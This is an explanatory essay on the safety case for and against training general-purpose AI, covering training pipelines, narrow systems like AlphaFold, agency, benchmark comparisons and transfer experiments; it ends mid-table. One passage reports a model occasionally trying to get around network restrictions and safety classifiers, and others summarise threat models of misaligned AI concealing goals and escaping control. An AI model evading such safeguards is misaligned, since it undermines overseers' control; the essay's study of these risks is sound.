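# Should AI Be Trained to Be General? The Safety Arguments For and Against

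## What is the difference between training a general system and training a narrow one?

A general-purpose AI system is a single trained model that people use for many unrelated jobs, such as writing software, translating contracts or searching the web. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other leading developers build their most capable products this way. A narrow system, such as a chess program, does well in only one or a few domains. Generality is the range of tasks a system does well, including tasks it never trained on, and it comes in degrees.

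People who work on AI safety, the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it, disagree about whether developers should aim for generality. Some fear that broad training tends to produce an agent, a system that chooses actions over many steps to bring about an outcome. They fear that this agent will have dangerous skills and perhaps aims that nobody gave it, so they would train on less. Others answer that narrower training makes the systems much less useful and may not make them much safer. Writers on the subject sometimes call a general agent a "mind", referring to what it can do and what it pursues, without claiming that it is conscious.

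Most of the dispute turns on the training regime, meaning the data, tasks, rewards and stages that developers use to make a model.

### How developers train a general model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every token xₜ in the data, where p is the probability the model gave to xₜ based on the tokens before it. Each term in the sum is close to zero when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0.

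That formula doesn't specify a subject, so the breadth comes from the data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, puts the corpus at more than ten trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. One network has to predict all of the text, which includes software code, mathematics, prose in many languages and synthetic text written by other models.

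Leading companies disclose much less about what comes next. The fullest recent account is the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The details surely differ at other laboratories, including the leading closed ones. The team pretrained its largest model, which has about 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens. It then ran a "midtraining" stage on about 1.9 trillion more, with the same prediction objective but better-chosen data: long documents, reasoning, code, and records of AI agents at work. During this stage, the amount of text the model could take in at once grew from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens.

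*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that midtraining is now standard in frontier models, both general and domain-specific. In one of its tests, 280 billion tokens of midtraining, mostly on natural software-engineering data, raised a model's score on a benchmark of long programming tasks from 11.7 to 15.7, with the same fine-tuning afterwards in both cases.

Then comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries things and the training program adjusts it toward whatever earned reward. OpenAI, in its safety documentation for GPT-5.5, describes using RL to train models to reason at length before they answer, trying different strategies and catching their own mistakes. The K2 team used RL in five domains:

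| Domain | What the model does | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Looks things up over many turns, then submits an answer | A second language model finds that the answer matches the known one |
| Tool use | Works in a live database, sometimes with a simulated customer | Automatic checks on the final state of the database, plus a grader model |
| Knowledge work | Runs code in a sandbox to produce documents and other files | A judge model's grade for the files |
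| Reasoning | Solves problems in mathematics, science and coding in one turn | Fixed rules, or a judge model where rules do not suffice |
| Instruction following | Obeys odd formatting demands, and admits when it does not know | Constraint checkers and a judge model |

The model made between 8 and 128 attempts at each task, and training favoured the attempts that did better than the rest of their group. Average reward rose moderately, from 69.3% to 80.3% in knowledge work and from 47.3% to 53.0% in tool use. The team trained a separate copy of the model in each of five domains, merged the copies by combining their parameters, and then trained the merged model on demonstrations.

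When training the model on search and knowledge work, the K2 team kept changing the names of the tools and the wording of the prompts so that it would not come to depend on one particular interface. This suggests that developers want the model to learn skills it can use beyond the training exercises.

### How developers train a single-purpose system

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, was trained more narrowly. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists have measured many of these shapes in the laboratory. During training, the network receives a protein's sequence, along with similar sequences from other organisms, and outputs a position for each atom. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference between the predicted structure and the measured one. Every example poses the same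 kind of problem. The training data doesn't include general text such as newspaper articles, and no later stage rewards the network for completing tasks in the world.

AlphaFold is a narrow system, but it still generalises, since its purpose is to predict protein structures that nobody has measured. The difference between narrow and general training must therefore be how far the new cases are from the ones the system was trained on.

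Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, made this distance central to *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), his report on why advanced AI might threaten humanity. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) In what Ngo calls the task-based approach, developers optimise a system specifically for each task it will do. In the generalisation-based approach, the system handles new tasks with little or no specific training by drawing on its experience with other tasks. *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, another writer's summary, uses chess as an example. A task-based system trains only on chess and becomes good at it. A general system trains on a wide variety of puzzles and games other than chess, and can then pick up chess.

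Ngo's example of the second approach was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that was trained only to predict text and then did well on other language tasks. He treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, partly because the line between one task and the next is arbitrary. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself and then faced humans, who play differently. Playing against humans could count as the same task or a new one.

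Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever data is plentiful, as in driving. But there are few chief executives to learn from, and nobody can simulate the job, so he thought a system that ran a company well would have to do so by generalising. Eric Drexler, who favours many specialised services over a single agent, expected more from task-based methods than Ngo did.

Six years on, the distinction separates stages of training better than whole systems. K2-Horizon's pretraining is a nearly pure case of the generalisation-based approach, and its five RL domains look a lot like the task-based approach applied on top. When someone now proposes a "narrow" model, it matters a great deal whether they mean a network like AlphaFold, which was trained on one kind of problem from the start, or a broad model that was later trained on one job.

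### Breadth, agency and autonomy

People arguing about general AI often conflate breadth, agency, and autonomy. Breadth is generality as defined above. Agency is the capacity to choose actions over many steps toward an outcome. Autonomy here means freedom to act without anyone's approval.

Part of the confusion is over vocabulary. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Ngo offered several readings of generality: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over days, weeks or months. The last reading makes long-running agency part of what "general" means, so general systems are agents by definition. Ngo grouped the readings because in all of them a system can't get by on memorised rules of thumb. But anyone asking whether breadth causes agency has to define the two separately.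 *Distilled* uses "agentic" and "autonomous" interchangeably, which makes it hard to say that a capable agent might still wait for permission.

For agency itself, Ngo lists six traits, each a matter of degree:

- self-awareness, or understanding that one is part of the world and affects it
- planning, or considering many possible sequences of behaviour
- consequentialism, or choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes
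- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future
- coherence, or working as a whole toward the chosen plan
- flexibility, or changing the plan when circumstances change

A calculator probably has none of these. A GPS navigator has a little consequentialism, in that it reroutes drivers around traffic.

A chess engine plans in the ordinary sense of the word, even though it is about as narrow as software gets and has no representation of anything beyond the board. It examines sequences of moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move that comes out best. It plans again after each reply from its opponent. Filan describes one common method, Monte Carlo tree search, as trying various sequences of actions, perhaps partly at random, to see how good each is likely to be.

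A pure text predictor is the reverse case. It can continue a legal brief or a recipe, but it outputs only a list of probabilities, and another program has to pick a token and feed it back in. Ngo could imagine such models improving until they answered questions no human can, while still having none of the six traits. He compares them to the human visual system, which does very useful processing without being "goal-directed" in its own right. He argues that agency is a set of capabilities that won't arise unless training selects for it.

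He also gives the opposing argument that systems which strategise over long periods do better in complex environments, so training there pushes toward agency, and developers have commercial reasons to want agents. On this point, events have gone the way he feared. The K2 team introduced records of agents at work when it began lengthening the model's context, well before RL, and its pretraining data already contained collections on planning and games. A broad predictor with little agency remains possible, so generality does not require much agency, but developers now mostly build such predictors as a step toward agents rather than as finished products.

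Autonomy differs from both because much of it lies outside the model. A coding agent that needs a person to approve each command becomes more autonomous when it is left to run overnight unattended, even though its parameters haven't changed. Autonomy also requires neither breadth nor much agency, since a thermostat operates all day without human approval. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reflects this separation in its threat model for misaligned AI, which requires three conditions together: people rely heavily on the system, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals autonomously and to conceal this from oversight. Only the third condition is a property of the model, since people decide how much to rely on it and what it can access.

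The separation isn't perfect, because an agent can exceed the permissions people have given it. During internal use, Anthropic found that Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Based on its own monitoring, Anthropic judged that the model did this to complete the user's task and not to pursue an independent goal.

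### Four places to narrow a system

Developers who want a narrower system can restrict its data, its tasks and rewards, the time horizon over which it earns reward, or its tools.

1. **Data.** AlphaFold's developers gave it proteins and nothing else. A milder version is data filtering, which removes chosen material from an otherwise broad corpus. OpenAI and Anthropic both filter their training data already, though OpenAI's stated targets include personal information and sexual content involving minors, which has little to do with keeping a model narrow.
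2. **Tasks and rewards.** A developer can leave whole domains out of RL. Each of K2-Horizon's five specialists practised in one domain only, but all of them started from the same broadly trained model and kept its knowledge.
3. **Time horizon.** In K2-Horizon's tool-use training, an episode came to average about 19 turns, and most of the reward depended on the state of the database at the end. An early move therefore earned credit for a much later result. A developer could instead score each step by itself. Taken to the limit, this gives a myopic system, one trained to care only about the immediate result of its next action. Ngo mentions myopic training as a way to build systems that consider only restricted kinds of plan.
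4. **Tools.** K2-Horizon's search specialist could search, fetch a page and submit an answer. The knowledge-work specialist could run code and shell commands, which opens up far more. Tools are also the easiest thing to restrict after training, though taking one away leaves whatever the model learned by using it.

The current pipeline is broad in all four respects, so training a narrower system would mean changing it. Much safety work instead takes the pipeline as given. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and concentrates on safeguards that developers can easily add to the current pipeline.

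### The worry as a chain of claims

The case against general training has several steps:

1. Broad training gives transfer, which is improvement on one task caused by training on another.
2. Transfer brings planning and dangerous skills, whether or not anyone wanted them.
3. These may come with goals that nobody intended.
4. The resulting agent may escape human control.

K2-Horizon offers a small example of the first step. After the merge, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 37.8 to 46.1, although the team had trained no specialist for it. But the knowledge-work specialist had practised shell commands, so the skill only had to transfer between similar tasks.

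Anthropic says it did not specifically train Opus 5 for cyber tasks, and that any ability the model has there "likely reflects general capability gains". If that is right, a developer can't keep a model from learning to hack merely by not training it to. This is Anthropic's own judgement, though, and the card reports no experiment to support it. Planning is more contested, particularly whether a trained model comes to search internally for ways to meet an objective of its own (researchers call such a model a mesa-optimiser).

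The argument that a system could develop unintended goals is more speculative. Ngo expects goals to generalise much as skills do, so a system that was always rewarded for gathering resources in a small simulation might pursue as many resources as possible in the real world. He cites humans as a precedent, because some people care about events centuries away even though evolution never selected for this.

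In his introduction, Ngo claims only a "significant chance" that superintelligent agents with large-scale, misaligned goals would gain control of humanity's future if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it. Someone who doesn't accept that AI would develop such goals has a reason to doubt this outcome. They still have to address the danger from AI's skills, because a model that can break into computers and has no goals of its own will do so for any user who asks.

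## Do general systems outperform specialised ones?

In work that depends on language, mathematics or code, the strongest systems are mostly general models, sometimes with extra training or software for the task. Specialised systems still lead on tasks with their own kind of data, such as predicting protein structure, and they are often much cheaper to run. A developer who built only specialised systems for safety reasons would therefore lose a lot in some fields and little in others.

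It is harder to establish how much of the general models' lead comes from breadth, because they have often had more computing power than their specialised rivals and a lot of training in the field being tested.

### Programming

The closest thing to a direct comparison of general and specialised systems is in programming. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives school students six problems, each worth 100 points, over two days. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and earn partial points for solving a subtask, such as a version with smaller inputs.

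OpenAI entered a specialised system called o1-ioi in 2024 and described it in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The team started from o1, a general model that OpenAI had trained with RL to reason at length, and gave it further RL on hard programming problems. Engineers then designed a contest strategy by hand:

1. Split each problem into its subtasks and have the model write 10,000 programs for each.
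2. Have the model write test inputs too, and group together the programs that give the same outputs on all of them.
3. Rank the groups with a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests, with weights tuned on earlier years' contests.
4. Submit the best program from the best group, beginning with the hardest subtask, until the 50 submissions run out.

The model scored 213 out of 600 points, in the middle of the field. Choosing its 50 submissions per problem at random would have earned about 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. So the model could often write a high-scoring program but had trouble picking it out from the others it wrote.

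OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a general model trained with more RL and given no contest-specific strategy. The team sampled about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. o3 scored 395.64 within the normal submission limit. During training, it had learned to check a fast program by comparing its output with that of a slow, simple one, which did part of the checking that engineers had built into o1-ioi.

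On Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, the original o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training on code raised it to 1807, and the hand-built strategy raised it to 2214. An early version of o3 reached 2724. The strategy was also hard to reuse elsewhere because it relied partly on the sample tests that contests publish. OpenAI pointed out that such tactics wouldn't work on a set of 65 project-style coding tasks that had no sample tests.

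This is weaker evidence for breadth than it looks. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1, and the version tested on the IOI problems was trained on more recent data, though that data ended before the contest took place. Both systems also began as broad language models, so neither is narrow in the way AlphaFold is. The system that o3 beat was an older general model with human-designed tactics added.

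Specialisation has done better since. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest-specific method of sampling and grouping programs that brought gpt-oss-120b, a general model anyone can download, to gold on the 2025 problems. Members of the same team, at the chip maker NVIDIA, then specialised the models themselves. For *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), they collected 22,000 contest problems, had a general model write out solutions with their reasoning, and trained two of NVIDIA's general models on the results. The larger one, Ultra-CC, scored 535.4 on the IOI 2026 problems while the contest was under way, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. The run was unofficial and unsupervised, and used up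 to 760 high-end graphics processors.

When each model gets one attempt per problem, the specialised models look less dominant:

| Model | IOI 2025, share of points | ICPC 2025 (university contest), share solved | LiveCodeBench Pro, share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano (general, small) | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nano-CC (the same model, specialised) | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (general, large) | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
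| Ultra-CC (the same model, specialised) | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (general, wrote the training solutions) | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM-5.2 (general) | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

The small specialised model uses 3 billion parameters for each token and roughly matches a general model from the same family that uses 55 billion. That saves a lot of computation for anyone who only wants contest programs. But GLM-5.2, a general model from another developer, beats both specialised models on all three tests.

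The specialised models also get much of their skill from general ones. For the 2026 contest, Ficek and colleagues retrained Ultra-CC on solutions that GLM-5.2 had written. This raised its IOI 2025 score to 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's own. The winning margin at IOI 2026 came from running the model many times. It wrote hundreds of programs per problem, submitted ten, and used the scores to write better ones, repeating this for five rounds. The published results for IOI 2026 compare this system only with human contestants, so they don't show whether GLM-5.2 would have done even better with the same procedure.

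### Mathematics

In July 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof proves theorems in a formal language that a computer can check, and people first had to translate the problems into that language. A year later, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary prose. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists a score of 42 out of 42 for Claude Opus 5 at the 2026 olympiad, though Anthropic reported that figure using its own grading protocol.

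Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, launched a harder test called FrontierMath in November 2024. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician's account, Epoch AI launched the test in direct response to the silver medal, and AI systems initially solved about 2% of the problems. The hardest part, Tier 4, followed in 2025 with 50 problems meant to be short research projects.

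The Tier 4 results compare general models working alone with general models inside a system built for mathematics. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a coordinating agent assigns work to other agents, which search the literature, write code and review one another's proofs. All the agents run on standard Gemini models with no custom training. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on the original Tier 4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone solved 19%.

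An example from the team's internal test set suggests that the gain comes partly from the choice of method. The co-mathematician reduced a problem about geometric tilings to a long list of true-or-false constraints and wrote a program to solve them. Gemini alone attempted a purely theoretical solution, which was far harder. But the co-mathematician also had up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on tokens, whereas Epoch's standard set-up caps them, so some of the improvement comes from more computation.

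Newer general models score much higher. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that its current flagship scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and that the other general models it lists scored between 73.2% and 87.8%. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports in *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen!* (2026) that Astra then solved the one problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch now considers the tier saturated.

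These scores are for a corrected set of problems, so part of the rise from 48 to 97.6 may come from the revision. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* dates the revision to June 2026, and its changelog lists 12 corrected Tier 4 problems and 7 removed ones, or 19 of the original 50. If all 19 had wrong answer keys, a perfect system would have scored only 62% on the original set.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. Readers may also worry that this access inflated the scores. But GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the ones Epoch had withheld, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Astra missed so few problems that, unless OpenAI has since gained access to more of them, it must have solved nearly all the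 withheld ones too.

General models are still far from mastering mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each. Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero.

### Science and medicine

Comparisons in the sciences also mostly favour general models, but they are less tightly controlled. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested how well models that handle both text and images reason about real experiments. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, against 25.0% for four models specialised in science. One of the four, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, reached 29.0% and beat several mid-tier general models.

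The paper states that it did not separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of model size and training, which can be large. In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026), three general models scored very differently on 300 open-ended astronomy questions: GPT-5.5 scored 0.67, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.39 and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 0.10. A gap of 12 percentage points between specialists and generalists could easily come from the specialists being smaller or older.

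In medicine, there is little evidence beyond examination results. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes that general models have sometimes matched or exceeded human accuracy on medical questions without medical fine-tuning. It found no conclusive evidence that specialised medical models consistently do better in daily clinical practice, but a hospital couldn't infer from this lack of evidence that the general model is safer.

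### Where specialised systems still lead

The clearest cases for specialised systems involve data that isn't language. AlphaFold learned from measured protein shapes, and a model trained mainly on text has no comparable data to learn from. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model with an architecture designed for weather, outperformed traditional forecasting systems.

Researchers have tried to apply language models to tables, time series and networks of connected objects by writing the data out as text. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reviews these attempts since about 2022. Many early studies reported gains without showing that the language model caused them. Meanwhile, specialised models that use no language have kept growing.

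Stockfish, a free chess engine that runs on a laptop, plays better than any human and far better than any general language model. Driverless taxis also rely on systems built for driving, which must react within a fraction of a second.

A general model can be useful for chess analysis without beating Stockfish, because it can run Stockfish. Zheng and colleagues designed the co-mathematician so that AlphaProof could later be added as a component. In this arrangement, the general system decides when to use the narrow one, which performs best on one step.

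Some developers go further and argue for very small models trained on one subject from the start. In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) built Mini-Enedina, a language model with 37.5 million parameters that only analyses how beams bend under load. They trained it on the output of physics simulations instead of text from the web. Every answer had the required structure, and the model's perplexity was 1.08, meaning it gave the correct next token a probability of about 93% on average. This shows that a tiny model can learn one well-defined job. However, the researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare it with a general model fine-tuned on the same data, so their results don't show that the tiny model does the job better.

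### Is breadth the reason general models win?

A clean test would train two models with the same computing budget, one only on one field and the other on everything, and then compare them in that field. None of the contests above did this.

The winners' training also included a lot of specialised practice. K2-Horizon was made by merging five specialist models, and OpenAI says Astra received "targeted training for professional environments". A general model trained this way is partly a collection of specialists that share one set of parameters.

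Leading models are also uneven across subjects. Lee breaks down Epoch's index of AI capabilities by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics, but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. This split suggests that breadth alone doesn't determine performance. It probably reflects differences in what each company chose to train its model on, though the index can't confirm this.

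On current evidence, a model confined to mathematics or code would probably perform worse than the leading general ones. The reason may not matter to a company choosing what to build, but it matters a lot to someone who wants narrower training on safety grounds. If the general models' skill in a field comes mostly from intensive practice in it, a narrow developer with enough money could match them there, but not if that skill depends on everything else they have learned.

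### The economic case for one general model

Leitão Filho and colleagues offer a compact way to think about the trade-off. They conjecture that

R · C ≤ f(B),

where R is how reliable a model is within a subject, C is how many subjects it covers, B is the computing budget, and f is some function that rises with the budget. With B fixed, covering more subjects means being less reliable in each. They have not proved this, and their case for specialisation also assumes that subjects are largely independent of each other.

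Developers of general systems can get around each condition. They don't hold B fixed, because one model can serve many customers. OpenAI's launch page for Astra includes endorsements from a legal software company, a trading firm and a maker of AI video tools, all using the same model at a standard price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A company that built a separate system for each of these customers would have to fund several development programmes, each with a smaller market from which to recover its costs.

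The assumption that skills are independent is also doubtful. Legal analysis and software debugging both require following long documents and noticing contradictions, so practice at one might help with the other. In one experiment, networks learned a narrow skill only when their training also covered broader material.

Pooling data across subjects helps even when a buyer cares about only one. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) examines this for political scientists who classify reports of armed conflict. When researchers built a dedicated model, ConfliBERT, the best general model of that type had been trained on about 3.3 billion tokens. The general model's modern counterpart has been trained on 2 trillion, a sample of human writing so big that it includes large amounts about conflict. The paper recommends fine-tuning the latest general model, though it expects some subjects will always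 need more than that.

Against all this stands the cost of running the model. A specialised model is worth building when

n × (c_g − c_s) > S,

where n is the number of requests, c_g and c_s are what each request costs with the general and the specialised model, and S is the cost of making the specialised one. Suppose that fine-tuning a small model costs $200,000 and saves one cent per request. It pays for itself after 20 million requests, which a large online shop might reach quickly and a law firm probably never would. This assumes equal quality. An expensive mistake can easily outweigh a saving of one cent.

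Buyers can also mix models by using a router, a program that sends each request to whichever model suits it. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* found that a router needed only two general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to capture all the benefit of always picking the best model in its test suite. A company could use the same method to send routine requests to a cheap specialist and the rest to an expensive general model.

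Reliability is the other argument for staying narrow. Engineers can test a beam-analysis model across the whole range of beams it will analyse, but nobody can list everything people will ask a general assistant. Leitão Filho and colleagues want narrow models to recognise questions outside their subject and decline them. They acknowledge that narrow training alone doesn't produce this behaviour and that developers have to build it in separately.

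## Does training on many tasks produce ability on new ones?

None of the contests between general and specialised systems isolated the effect of broad training. Researchers can come much closer to isolating it with small models and simulated games, where they control how many tasks a system trains on. In those experiments, more varied training usually produces ability on new tasks. But most of the new tasks closely resemble the training tasks, and performance often drops sharply on those that don't.

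Language models are harder to study because nobody can list every task in their pretraining data. Training them on one subject sometimes improves their performance on others, but it is often unclear whether a new skill carried over or they only got better at using what they already knew.

### How a small model stops memorising

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on a simple statistical exercise. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The model receives another list of eight random numbers, x, and a target

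y = w·x + noise,

where w·x means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. After several such pairs, all made with the same w, the model has to predict y for a new x. It sees at most 16 pairs, and its parameters don't change while it sees them, so it has to work out the task from the examples in front of it. Researchers call this in-context learning.

The team drew M different versions of w and trained models only on those. They varied M but kept total training fixed at 128 million sequences of examples. Then they tested the models on versions of w that had not been used in training.

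A model can predict well in two ways. One is to memorise all M versions, check how well each fits the examples so far, and average them, giving each version wᵢ a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This lookup strategy is the best possible one for the training tasks. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates w directly:

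ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here X holds the inputs seen so far, y holds their targets, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression doesn't need a list of known tasks, and it is the best strategy when w could be anything.

Suppose, for example, that w is a single number that was always 2 or 5 in training, and the model is now given a task where w is 3. It is given two examples, 3 for x = 1 and 6 for x = 2. For x = 4, the right answer is 12. Lookup picks 2, which fits the examples better than 5, and predicts 8. Ridge regression with σ² = 0.25 estimates w as 15/5.25, or about 2.86, and predicts 11.4.

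When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformers behaved like a lookup table, doing as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, they behaved more like ridge regression, and eventually they nearly matched it on tasks they had never seen.

Next, the researchers increased the amount of training without adding tasks. With roughly a thousand to 16,384 tasks, this made the models less like ridge regression, as one would expect if more practice on the same tasks encourages memorising. From 32,768 tasks upward, it moved the models closer to ridge regression, even though lookup would have scored better on the training objective. So below the threshold, adding more data from the same tasks makes the model worse at new ones.

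Training on every possible task is unlikely to explain this. When the team lengthened w from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the threshold only rose from about 2¹⁴ tasks to 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶, while the number of possible tasks grew exponentially. The models still solved new tasks, even though the training tasks made up a shrinking share of the possible ones. Larger models didn't necessarily need less variety. Among the smaller transformers, adding layers raised the threshold, presumably because a larger model can memorise more.

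Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues found a similar change with images in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022). They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and made thousands of tasks by scrambling the pixels and reassigning the labels differently for each one. Models trained on few tasks memorised them all and gained nothing from seeing examples. Models trained on more tasks used the examples to recognise which training task they were facing. Models needed at least 8,192 tasks to learn from the examples themselves and improve on new tasks.

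A transformer trained only on scrambled digits could learn to label other kinds of picture. After 99 examples, it labelled the next image correctly 62.2% of the time for clothing and 53.4% for Japanese characters, where guessing would give 10%. It managed only 19.4% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, but an ordinary learning algorithm with no prior training got 14.8%, so the photographs were hard to learn from so few examples. Varied training tasks weren't enough unless the network could also hold many examples in memory. An older type of network trained on the same tasks reached only 25.4% on the digits, compared with 73.7% for the transformer.

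In the regression experiment, every new task was still a regression task from the same distribution. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes a harder test, in which researchers trained models only on versions of w within a certain angle of one direction, then tested them on versions pointing almost the opposite way. The models succeeded only once the training angle reached about 120 degrees, which covers well over half of all possible directions. A developer therefore can't rely on the number of tasks alone, because training on many similar tasks may still produce a specialist.

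Models can extrapolate to some extent when their tasks share a hidden structure. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which a model learns what its tasks have in common and then learns their differences much faster. If the training tasks are varied enough, the model can handle cases that had zero probability in training. The same pattern appeared in transformers like GPT-2, though with synthetic tasks rather than ordinary text.

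### Agents in simulated worlds

These small models only made predictions. To test whether variety has the same effect on agents, DeepMind built XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates games automatically. A goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The program can also change the terrain, the objects and the other players.

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) used RL to train an agent on 700,000 of these games. The training program kept choosing new tasks to suit the agent's current ability, which worked much better than picking them at random. The agent then earned some reward in every held-out test task that a human could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

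"Some reward" is an easy standard to meet, because a player earns it whenever its goal happens to be met. Every game also used the same controls and physics, with objects in four shapes and three colours. Still, brief extra training on a new task improved the agent a great deal, while agents trained on it from scratch often failed completely.

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, also had to discover hidden rules, such as which two objects turn into a third when they come close together. It could try a task several times and remember its earlier attempts. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) compared it with people on 30 hand-made tasks that were not in its training set. On most of them, the agent improved over repeated attempts about as quickly as the humans, although the humans played with some lag.

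The team also tested breadth directly by training agents of two sizes on a pool of either 200 million or 25 billion tasks. Agents trained on the larger pool did better on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on the smaller one. The difference was greater for the larger agents, which fits the finding that bigger models have more capacity to memorise a limited set of tasks.

Training on billions of tasks taught AdA to experiment, but the agent still failed at a task that required using one object as a tool to move another. Humans could do this task, but such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Human demonstrations sometimes helped the agent a lot, but they couldn't make up for what the training tasks lacked.

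Agents have since moved on to commercial video games:

- **SIMA 2.** *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that clearly beat its predecessor in two games it hadn't trained on, ASKA and Minecraft. But it runs on a Gemini model, whose pretraining data almost certainly included a lot of text about Minecraft.
- **NitroGen.** Researchers trained this agent on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, *NitroGen* (2026) reports success rates up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than those of models trained from scratch. That is the best case and not an average.
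- **Game-TARS.** This agent came close to human players or beat them in most of the unfamiliar browser games in one test. However, *Game-TARS* (2025) counts its best result from at least five runs of each game, which flatters an inconsistent player.

Training on other games can also make agents worse at new ones. *IPR-1* (2025) trained agents on up to several hundred games and tested them on 50 unseen ones. Training on a separate set of games helped with unfamiliar camera perspectives but made the agents worse at unfamiliar physics, which the paper attributes to interference. An agent used to one kind of gravity might plausibly do worse under another than an agent with no expectations about gravity.

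### From mathematics to other subjects

Many developers train language models heavily on mathematics, partly because a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains did not carry over to other subjects. The gains carried over better in models trained with RL than in models trained with supervised learning, which teaches a model to reproduce worked solutions.

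The 20 models differed in many other ways, so the team ran a controlled comparison using one base model, Qwen3-14B, and one set of mathematics problems. They trained one copy of the model on correct solutions written by a larger model, and another with RL that rewarded correct answers.

| Test | Subject | Before | After supervised training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
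| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

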